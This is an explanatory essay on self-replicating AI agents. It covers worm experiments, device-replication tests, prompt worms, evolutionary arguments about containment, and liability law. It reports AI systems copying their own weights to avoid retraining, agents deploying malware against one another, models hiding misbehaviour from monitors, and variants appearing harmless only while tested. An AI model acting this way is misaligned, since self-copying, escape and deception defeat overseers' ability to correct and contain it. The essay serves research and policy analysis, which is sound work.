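The worm described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) needed GPUs on only some of its hosts. The researchers, mainly from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge, designed it so that copies on weaker machines could send queries to copies that ran the model. A small connected device could therefore run the harness and help the worm spread, as long as it could reach a stronger infected machine.

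The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included servers, office computers and small devices. They had planted at least one weakness in each machine, of a kind common in real networks. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

In the main runs, every copy of the worm used a shared pool of GPUs so that the researchers could run several experiments at once. These runs therefore did not test whether the worm could supply its own computing power. In separate tests, the worm installed its own model on a GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers also wrote tools that handled much of the copying, because the agent made too many errors without them. With these tools, it copied itself to 88 per cent of the machines it had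 broken into. Palisade's agents had to work out the transfer and installation themselves.

Individual break-ins succeeded 44 per cent of the time, and complete attacks about 37 per cent of the time, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The worm made up for failures by trying again, but in an average run 12 or 13 machines still had no copy after a week. The attempts were probably not independent, since copies of the same model tend to fail on the same machines. If they were independent, five attempts on a machine, each with a 37 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one success about 90 per cent of the time.

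Patching would be less effective against such a worm than against one that always uses the same flaw. The researchers set up three more machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm read public information about the flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners would therefore have to fix many different weaknesses, including new ones soon after they become public.

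Guan and colleagues made the network much easier to infect than a real one. Every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half of them, because it queried the model hundreds of times for each target. On a network where most machines were secure, it would also spend time on targets it could not enter.

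Several times, the agent changed its own code after failing to break in or copy itself. The researchers had anticipated this and placed all containment measures outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not alter them. They blocked outgoing traffic by default and supplied software downloads from stored copies instead of the internet. They also added a cryptographic check meant to stop the worm from running outside the test environment, and they inspected each host directly because a worm that can rewrite itself can also produce false logs. They report that these precautions were sufficient.

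### Models too large for the devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether AI models could spread through televisions and kitchen appliances, which are far more common than GPU servers and often less secure. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the experiments.

In one experiment, the researchers split Gemma4-26B, an open-weight model with about 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, writing 500 tokens takes 21 minutes. If copying took 30 steps of 500 tokens each, the writing alone would take nearly 11 hours.

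In another test, a model had to spread through eight simulated Android devices, using a connection the researchers had deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But the model itself, which occupies more than a terabyte, ran on a separate server throughout. On each device it reached, it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size. If the number of television boxes needed scales with the number of parameters, GLM-5.2 would require about 430.

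No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete them all in order, Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The models that could complete the sequence were therefore too large for the devices.

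Small models may improve without any change to their weights. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation when copies read notes left by earlier copies. Anthropic expects small models to match the ability of today's successful ones by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, they would still have to run at a useful speed on cheap devices.

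Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's projection that a replicator of this kind might have a "doubling time of days". Digital Trends gives roughly one day. To estimate how far it could spread, Anthropic's researchers drew on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly television boxes, that exceeded two million at its peak. They call their estimates rough because they rest on one type of device and one past outbreak. An outside academic quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified the work.

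If each copy needed 15 boxes, two million boxes could hold about 133,000 copies. Starting from one copy, reaching that number would take 17 doublings, or about seven weeks if each doubling took three days. At that speed, defenders could keep R at or below 1 by removing each copy within about four days on average. A company could probably do this on its own network, but owners of cheap devices have little reason to clean them, as Mirai showed. If nobody cleaned the boxes for 100 days, each copy would make about 23 more while free boxes were plentiful.

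### Copying instructions instead of weights

An agent can avoid these hardware limits by copying only its instructions and memory and using a model that runs on a company's servers. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that discussion has focused on copying weights, although their size makes them hard for current models to move. An agent's instructions and notes can be small text files. If they took up 100 kilobytes, Qwen3.5-122B's files would be more than a million times larger. A copy could run on an ordinary computer and still use the most capable models, so it would not face the trade-off between size and ability in Anthropic's tests.

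These copies need accounts, which the companies that run the models can block. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes Anthropic's version, in which an agent steals people's logins to commercial AI services and uses them to run its model. Whether the copies multiplied would depend on how quickly they found new logins and how quickly companies cancelled the old ones. Copied instructions may well spread before copied weights do, because they require less of the host, but they should be easier to stop.

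Some of what an AI agent would need to spread itself already exists outside tests. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, a blog post, describes an attack that installed OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, on people's computers without their knowledge. The attack shows that someone can distribute such a program to many people unnoticed, although it was not self-replication and the attacker apparently gave the installed agents no instructions. The post predicts a worm that would use the logins on each machine to spread through open-source software projects. This seems plausible because the Shai-Hulud worm already spread in much the same way without an AI agent.

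A self-repeating prompt needs even less, because it has no program of its own. Hindustan Times' *What does the world’s first AI worm mean for you?* describes Morris II, which researchers built in 2024 and tested in a controlled environment. An email carried a hidden instruction, and an AI email assistant that followed it could copy it into the messages it sent. If an infected assistant wrote to 20 people, and one in ten had an assistant that also followed the instruction, R would be 2. The operator of the email service could stop the spread by filtering the text or changing how the assistant treats instructions in messages.

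*The rise of Moltbook* reports that researchers found hidden instructions in 506 (2.6 per cent) of the posts they sampled from a forum for AI agents. An instruction can spread by itself only if it makes the agents that read it repeat it, and the count does not show how many of these instructions did so.

### Copying without instructions, and outside tests

In the main experiments, researchers told the systems to copy themselves or built them to do so, so the success rates measure ability rather than tendency. The evidence on tendency is mixed. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system detected during another task that somebody intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. Its training had included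 documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. They also note that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although the measured capability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Models thus seem to copy themselves mainly when the situation gives them a reason to.

An AI agent may also release self-replicating software other than itself. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on one piece of software, each with orders to translate it into a different programming language. They deployed self-replicating malware against one another. A test that checked only for copies of Claude would have missed the malware.

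As of October 2026, no AI agent was known to have completed the whole process outside a test. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," Anthropic wrote in its report, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV or oven* (2026), but it added that agents were getting better at the individual steps. Earlier that year, the company's models had reached real systems from faulty test environments, but only as single copies. A small outbreak could go unnoticed, however, particularly on household devices that nobody monitors.

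## Whether selection defeats imperfect containment

Nobody has yet had to contain an AI system that spreads and evolves, so predictions about containing one rest on biology, digital organisms and mathematical models. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 that containment that works almost every time will still fail, because evolution favours the systems that escape. Boudry thinks they have misjudged how close AI is to evolving in that way.

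### The argument for complete control

People do the selecting in a breeder scenario, while the environment does it in an ecosystem scenario. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

Most evolution in AI research today is breeding, in which people decide what to select for. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions two of the paper's examples. EvoPrompt uses evolution to improve written instructions for language models, and AutoML-Zero evolved short programs that rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning. Who does the selecting doesn't determine where the variants run. Tierra was an ecosystem, in which no one chose the programs that reproduced,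 but it ran in memory that Ray had set aside for it.

AI systems and people draw on the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. This requires no hostility and little intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates far more intelligent mammals, and cyanobacteria made much of the planet hostile to earlier life by giving off oxygen. But the prediction assumes that nothing else, such as a shortage of suitable machines, stops the replicator's growth first.

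Müller and colleagues think that imperfect containment will not stop AI from multiplying. In a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they argue that an imperfect measure against an evolving organism undermines itself, because it selects most strongly for ways around it. Widespread use of antibiotics made bacteria resistant in this way. Müller and colleagues therefore want AI reproduction to stay under complete central human control.

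Imperfect containment does select for variants that evade it. If a control destroys 90 per cent of ordinary copies each round but never catches a certain variant, the ratio of that variant to the rest grows tenfold each round. If it destroys 99.9 per cent, the ratio grows a thousandfold. But a stricter control also helps the defenders, because it leaves fewer ordinary copies in which such a variant could arise.

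### What a one-in-a-billion variant needs

If each copy independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying a change that gets it past a barrier, the chance that none of *n* copies carries one is (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ. For a billion copies this is about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one gets past is about 63 per cent. For three billion copies that chance rises to about 95 per cent.

Here *n* counts every copy ever made, not only those running at one time. A population capped at a million, with every copy replaced each round, produces a billion copies in 1,000 rounds, so the cap delays the variant but does not prevent it.

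Keeping R below 1 works much better. If 1,000 copies escape and each leaves 0.5 successors on average, there will be about 2,000 copies in total before they die out. The chance that any of them is an evading variant is about one in 500,000. Even if 1,000 more escaped every week, the total would take about 9,600 years to reach a billion. Containment would be far from complete, since copies would keep escaping and reproducing, but evading variants would rarely arise. But this depends heavily on the rate of evading changes. At one in a million instead of one in a billion, the first such variant would arise after about ten years on average.

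A variant that appears must also last, and several things can prevent that.

- Its copies must inherit the change. If each carrier leaves 1.2 copies but only 80 per cent of them inherit it, the average number of new carriers is 0.96 and the lineage dies out.
- It must find hosts. If R would be 2 on a network where every machine was vulnerable, patching 60 per cent of the machines reduces it to 0.8.
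- Its R must be above 1, and it also needs some luck. With an R of 1.2, in the earlier example where each copy left two successors or none, two lineages in three died out anyway. At those odds, the chance that a billion copies produce a lasting lineage is 28 per cent, not 63.

Combining barriers helps most if a variant has to pass them all at once. If it can pass the first and multiply before facing the second, its descendants may reach the billion copies needed for one to get past the second.

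All of this assumes that changes are random. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a mathematical model to compare random change with two faster kinds of evolution. A population that relies on selection alone can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour is rare at the start. If individuals also pass on what they have learned, the population no longer depends on a rare variant. If they also generate several versions of themselves and keep the best, it adapts fastest, provided that learning is effective enough. The figure of one in a billion means little for such agents. But copies of the same model tend to try the same things, so a billion copies may do little better than one.

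### The case that AI is domesticated

The worry about AI evolving out of control is much older than the 2026 paper. Doyne Farmer, who had helped persuade Ray to use a virtual computer, argued with Belin in 1991 that self-reproducing artificial life could escape human control. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks revived the idea in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition among AI companies already amounts to natural selection, and that it will give AI systems the drives of evolved creatures, such as self-preservation, dominance and accumulating resources. Hendrycks goes further than Müller and colleagues, who say only that AI is approaching Darwinian evolution.

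Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that the more closely people direct evolution, the less it resembles the blind selection that made animals selfish. People decide which AI systems to copy, and they want obedient, harmless ones. Even fierce market competition would favor docile systems if those are the ones that sell.

Boudry adds that decades of selection have made chess computers far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. If a company finds that its model deceives people, it retrains the model, so deception makes a model less likely to be copied unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues cite as a step towards open evolution, selected parent agents largely by their performance on coding tests that people had set.

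Müller and colleagues object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, so even if its developer selected for docility, later users may select for attracting attention, getting past filters or attacking computers. Boudry replies that farmers bred most crops and domestic animals in this decentralised way. He thinks that having many breeders with different aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. If criminals breed an AI system for attacks, the harm comes from their intentions and not from blind evolution. This distinction matters for explaining the system's behaviour, but much less for containing it, because the owner of an infected computer has the same problem either way, and criminals who keep copying whatever gets past the filters are selecting for evasion.

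Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine when selection would favour helpfulness. In their model, copies of one AI system share weights and equipment, so they can all fail together. People then restore some of the copies, and if they prefer the ones that helped them, helpful copies are more likely to be restored.

Suppose that in nine rounds out of ten, a helpful copy leaves 1.5 successors and a self-serving copy leaves 2. In the tenth, a shared failure destroys every copy, and people restore only the helpful ones. A lineage in which every copy is self-serving ends at the first failure. A lineage in which 40 per cent of copies are helpful grows fastest in the long run. But if more than about 31 per cent of the self-serving copies also return, either because people restore them by mistake or because they can restore themselves, the fastest-growing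 lineage has no helpful copies.

Domestication therefore lasts only while people can tell which systems are helpful and the systems still need people. Boudry's argument fits current AI fairly well, since people still supply the machines and choose what to run on them. It is less reassuring about agents that can find their own machines.

### Failures that testing misses

Müller and colleagues replied to Boudry in July 2026, arguing that even breeding can go wrong because developers can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, and tests may miss rare failures. Suppose a new version does something dangerous in one task out of 100,000. Testers who run 10,000 tasks have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If people then give its copies ten million tasks a day, the failure will happen about 100 times a day.

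In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is a risk but points out that people bred dogs for millennia without understanding genetics. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because breeders selected animals for traits such as milk or fur, which did not help them escape control, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may. An agent that runs commands can use the same skills to repair software and to install a copy of itself, whereas a chess computer can only choose moves, however strong it is. Palisade's tests fit this pattern. The newer Claude models' gains came mainly from installing software, and did not require anyone to select them for copying.

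The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that it would give AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to replicate. Boudry answers that apparent deception by these systems is imitation of human writing. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but a deployed model's future copying does not depend on whether it fools anyone. That seems right for a single conversation, but developers also use tests to decide which version to release, and a version that fools its testers gets copied more. The programs that played dead in Ofria's tests in Avida gained this advantage without intending anything.

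In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) reaches a similar result for a breeder scenario, in which AI programs design their successors and people decide how much computing each one gets. If fooling the evaluators adds to a program's score, selection favours both ability and deception. For example, a program that earns seven points for real ability and three for deception will get more computing than one that earns eight for ability alone. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. That would remove some opportunities for flattery, but objective tests can also be gamed, as when GenProg passed its tests by returning an empty list.

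Harsher penalties do not necessarily help. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours real compliance only if penalties are strong enough to discourage misbehaviour but not so strong that hiding it is more advantageous than complying. Hiding can become more advantageous when tests also penalise some copies that did comply. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of copies that openly break a rule, 20 per cent of those that comply and 10 per cent of those that have evolved to look compliant. The table shows how many successors each type would leave on average if breaking the rule increases that number and hiding the breach reduces it.

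| Penalty for a flagged copy | Breaks the rule openly | Complies | Hides its breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| Loses half its successors | 1.65 | 2.16 | 2.09 |
| Loses all its successors | 0.30 | 1.92 | 1.98 |

With no penalty, the open rule-breakers do best. A moderate penalty favours compliance, but the maximum penalty favours hiding. Reducing false alarms from 20 to 10 per cent would make compliance the best strategy again even at the maximum penalty, with 2.16 successors against 1.98. A more accurate test may therefore do more to encourage compliance than a harsher penalty.

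Something like this has already happened in training. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and kept doing it. These models were not replicating, so the experiment supports the argument about tests more than the one about open evolution. It is also relevant to the proposal to evolve AI in a sealed environment and release only systems that pass testing. The blog post *Evolving AI* (2026) asks whether such a system might convince its testers that it was safe and behave unsafely only after release.

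### What evidence would settle the dispute

Boudry and his opponents agree on much. He accepts that AI systems reproducing without supervision would be dangerous and very hard to eradicate, and he thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape. Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe.

They also seem to agree that no AI system yet meets all the conditions for evolution without human help. The Brighter Side of News reports the paper's view that people still provide the maintenance AI systems need, and that deployment policies limit open-ended evolution. They disagree about how near such a system is. Tests have shown some of what such evolution requires. Copies of the Toronto worm rewrote their own code, and Anthropic's copies did better after reading their predecessors' notes. But the researchers supplied the machines, and neither test showed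 altered copies displacing unaltered ones.

Observing a population in which nobody chose the survivors could settle this question. To show selection, some copies would have to change and pass the change to their descendants, and the changed lineage would have to keep a higher R than the others for several generations. Under the thresholds Rana and Singh propose, regulators would look for these conditions. If long experiments with plenty of free hosts kept failing to produce such a lineage, that would support Boudry's view.

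It is harder to judge whether breeding can turn into open evolution unnoticed. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals and plants that returned to the wild, finds that domestication can make an organism less able to thrive there, but that some lineages do so anyway. Owners notice when a pig has left its pen, but a change in which traits selection favors may be visible only in data about the population.

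Harris uses a standard result called the Price equation, which can help here. If copying does not itself alter a trait, the trait's average value changes each round by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*)

where *z* is the trait, *f* is the number of copies a variant leaves and *f̄* is the average of *f*. The covariance is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies, even if nobody meant to select for it.

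Suppose developers select programs for coding ability, but 10 per cent of the programs restart after somebody stops them. These leave 1.2 copies each per round, while the others leave one. Their share rises to 11.8 per cent after the first round, which would be easy to miss, and to about 81 per cent after twenty. A lineage record that included traits nobody had selected for would reveal the shift. The programs would still be under domestication if the developers' scores explained nearly all the differences in copying, but the breeder scenario would be giving way to an ecosystem if unscored traits such as restarting explained a growing part.

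The remaining disagreement is about how much caution the uncertainty justifies. Müller and colleagues cite the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further, arguing that if the range of expert opinion includes the possible collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome in that range.

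Boudry objects that this ignores the harm restrictions do. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots even though the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. His examples are a stronger objection to the worst-case rule than to the Rio wording, which already requires measures to be cost-effective. He also accepts that catastrophic, irreversible risks may need a special rule.

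Boudry expects a long contest between defenders and AI systems that have gone wild, as with computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. The comparison gives some reason to expect that people would survive, but not that the harm would be small, since computer worms have done a great deal of damage. It also assumes that defenders will keep up, although human programmers made most of the improvements in past viruses.

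Some observations could narrow the range of risk that people should accept, but none can decide the exact level. A restriction that costs $1 billion a year and helps prevent a $10 trillion disaster pays for itself if it lowers the disaster's yearly probability by more than one in 10,000. Nobody can currently estimate the probability that closely. The best evidence would come from small escapes. The worst case would look less likely if defenders kept removing them as new variants appeared, and much more likely if even one lineage survived a determined clean-up by changing.

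That evidence would come only from escapes, which is a good reason to take precautions that impose little burden now. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so both sides already accept at least one such precaution. Complete central control over the copying of all AI models would be far more burdensome, because it would end the free distribution of open-weight models.

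## Who is responsible, and what rules exist

A ban on releasing self-replicating agents works only if someone is held responsible for breaking it. For an ordinary product, that is usually the maker, who chose the design. But *Robot Evolution* describes evolving machines as "second-order engineering", in which people design a process that then designs the machine. They decide how the process mixes, varies and selects designs, but they may never have seen the design that causes harm five hundred generations later. The paper therefore calls for ethical and safety rules to apply to the process, because that is the part people still design.

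### The responsibility gap

*Dylematy etyczne związane z ewolucją robotów* (Maternowska, 2023) summarises the argument behind the term "responsibility gap", which the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, which seems fair as long as they can predict its behaviour. If the machine learns or evolves, they no longer can, so blaming them seems unfair. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody will answer for some of the harm they do.

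Maternowska also describes a later classification with four kinds of gap. The first occurs when nobody could have foreseen or prevented the harm. The second occurs when a user cannot explain a system's decision to the person it affects, and the third when a public body relies on private experts whom the public cannot question. The fourth occurs when people who could prevent harm don't realise that this is their job, or have no reason to do it. For example, the makers of the cameras that Mirai infected could have given each camera its own password, but they lost nothing by not doing so.

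She adds that bureaucracies and corporations created gaps in blame long before machines could learn, because many people each contribute a little to what the organisation does. Evolving replicators make this problem worse, because evolution also shapes what they do.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that a system must meet to remain under human control even when nobody is steering it. The paper is mainly about autonomous weapons, but *Robot Evolution* applies its account to evolving robots.

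The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would stop if there were a good reason to stop. Good behavior so far isn't enough to meet the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

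An evolving replicator has a similar weakness, because selection favours variants that leave more copies. As long as people remove every harmful variant, harmless variants leave more copies, and the population appears to respond to human reasons. The programs that played dead in Ofria's tests show that a variant can also leave more copies by appearing harmless only while it is being tested.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think that only commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both requirements. A company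 that tests AI agents could have the same problem if the staff who know what a model can do assume that the test environment is closed, and the staff who set up the environment don't know what the model can do.

A system can meet both conditions without being good. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and so does a criminal whose worm does what he intended. There is no responsibility gap in such cases, because the culprit is responsible even if the police never find him.

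### Do ancestry records meet the tracing condition?

*Robot Evolution* notes that people can log every robot's specification and family tree, and inspect each new specification before building the robot. But it concludes that the tracing condition is not yet met, because nobody understands well enough how evolution will unfold. This seems right, because the condition requires a person who understands what a change does, and a record of ancestry shows only what changed and when.

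Thompson had all 1,800 bits of his evolved circuit's configuration and could have kept every ancestor's, but he still could not fully explain how the circuit worked. The lineage record of the Darwin Gödel Machine was more useful because the changes were in readable program code, so the researchers could see how one version had cheated. A record therefore helps most when a person can read the changes, and much less when the changes are to a neural network's weights.

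Someone also has to read the record. If a population produces 1,000 altered copies a day and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 21 people working eight-hour days. At 100,000 altered copies a day, it takes about 2,100 people. Reviewers could use software to choose the most suspicious changes, but they would have to understand what that software might miss. After an escape, the record gets no new entries unless the escaped copies keep sending reports.

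Ancestry records are still worth keeping because they can show which developer a captured copy came from and at which step a harmful trait appeared. This helps both courts and the people trying to stop the next outbreak. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just a way to find someone to blame afterwards.

It is uncertain how useful their account would be in court. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* says the concept has remained rather vague and contested in law. It also notes that having a person involved does not guarantee control if the system works much faster or on a much larger scale than people can supervise. A worm that doubles every few seconds is an extreme example of such a system.

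### Blaming the release

One answer to Matthias, who treats unpredictability as an excuse, is that there is no responsibility gap if somebody chose to release the replicator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this reasoning, called tracing, with two examples. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of an accident, but we blame him for the earlier decision to drink and drive. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. By the same reasoning, a designer who releases a program knowing that nobody can predict its descendants is to blame for taking that risk.

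This is convincing when someone deliberately releases a replicator onto machines without the owners' consent. Every replicator uses its hosts' resources, so at least that harm is easy to foresee. The designer need not have predicted which further harms would follow.

It works less well for accidents. Ray's team had permission from the owners of its machines and limited what the organisms could reach, yet Tierra still congested other people's networks. The team deserves some criticism for underestimating the traffic, but much less than someone who releases a worm. If a thief steals a well-guarded replicator and releases it, most of the blame falls on the thief, as it would on someone who tampered with a driver's brakes.

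Holding whoever released the software responsible is also hard when many people contributed to it. Suppose fifty people in turn modify an open-weight agent and publish their versions, and the last version starts to copy itself. Perhaps none of them released anything that was dangerous by itself. The last person is the obvious one to blame, unless an earlier change caused the copying but had no visible effect until the last version.

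### United States v. Morris

American courts faced a simpler version of this problem after the Internet Worm of 1988. Morris had tried to limit how many copies ran on each machine but misjudged how often new ones would arrive. A jury convicted him under a 1986 provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The provision applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby damaged information or prevented authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000.

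Morris appealed, arguing that the word "intentionally" also applied to the damage, so the government had to prove he meant to stop people from using their computers. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991). It relied heavily on the 1984 version of the law, in which Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress put "intentionally" only before the access. The judges acknowledged that some remarks in the congressional reports supported Morris's reading, but found the provision's wording, structure and purpose more persuasive.

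Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorisation, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that he had used the mail program and another program for something other than their intended purpose, exploiting flaws in them to get into computers. The worm was also designed to spread to machines where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords.

The trial court sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service, a $10,050 fine, and the cost of his supervision. Dealing with the worm cost an estimated $200 to more than $53,000 per installation, so the fine would have covered less than a fifth of the cost at the installation with the highest estimate.

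Under the ruling, a designer who misjudges how far a replicator will spread has no defence if the entry itself was intentional and unauthorised. Kerr, writing in the *New York University Law Review*, notes that another appeals court rejected a similar argument in 1996. This approach is close to blaming the designer for the release, since the law requires a guilty intention only for that first step.

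But a researcher whose program escapes a closed test through a fault would probably not have committed this offence, because the Senate had wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The case leaves open whether someone who starts an AI agent "intentionally accesses" a computer that the agent decides to break into. The court had no reason to consider this, because Morris had written the break-in methods himself.

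An access rule has another weakness. In a discussion published by the National Academies Press, the lawyer Mark Rasch said that someone allowed to use a public bulletin board could upload a virus to it and perhaps escape liability, because he had not entered without permission. Congress later added an offence that does not depend on access. As printed in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, it applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program and intentionally causes damage without authorisation. This covers Rasch's example, but not a designer who had permission to run a replicator and did not intend damage.

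### Products that change after sale

Civil law can make a company pay for harm that nobody intended. Under strict product liability, the victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, no matter how a company supplies it. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, these new EU rules cover products that reach the market or enter service later than 9 December 2026.

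The directive requires courts to consider how a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale affects whether it is defective. Its introductory text adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour, so a developer cannot escape liability simply by saying that the program evolved the behaviour by itself. If continuous learning changes an AI system substantially, the law treats it as a new product from that moment, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again.

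A manufacturer can still normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within its control, and control includes the ability to supply updates. If a company sells an agent and one copy changes so that it copies itself and rejects updates, the company can argue that it no longer controls that copy. This argument is stronger the more completely the copy has escaped. The victim can reply that the agent was already defective when sold because it could develop such behaviour. The law's introductory text supports the victim's argument, but courts have not yet settled the point.

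Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might argue that no one could have predicted a particular mutation, but after decades of surprises in digital evolution, they would find it hard to claim that no one could have known an evolving program might behave unexpectedly. Member states may remove this defence for specific types of product if that is in the public interest.

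The directive also helps victims who cannot explain how a complicated system works. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, which could include its lineage records, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if the victim shows this is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

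A larger problem for victims of replicators is the short list of losses that the directive covers.

| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A copy deletes a family's photographs, and recovering them costs money | Yes, if the copy was a defective commercial product |
| A robot takes apart a private house | Yes, on the same condition |
| A copy adds $5 to a household's electricity bill | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
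| A company spends days removing copies | No, because only natural persons can claim |
| Traffic slows other people's connections | No, unless it leads to injury or damage that the directive covers |
| A free program, written as a hobby, causes any of these losses | No, unless somebody built it into a commercial product |

A manufacturer is also exempt if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A replicator that escapes from a university laboratory may therefore fall outside the directive, even if the directive would cover a commercial product with the same fault. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people even when the companies are not at fault, but that this no-fault liability will not cover lost money.

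EU countries are also putting the rules into national law at different speeds. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in October that Germany had taken significant steps while Spain was at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no draft law in Ireland five days before the deadline. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products too, but its final report is expected only in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

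Italy has gone further with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets people harmed by an AI system claim directly from the liability insurer and creates a rebuttable presumption that the system caused the harm (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*). The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards from a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life or safety. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for EU-wide rules on AI liability in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

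### Dangerous activities and kept animals

Some strict liability does not require a defect. In American law, people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The court held that people who bring something onto their land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes are liable for the damage if it does. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. An evolving replicator seems a stronger candidate for this treatment than most AI systems, because care reduces the chance of escape but does not eliminate it, and one escape can produce any number of copies.

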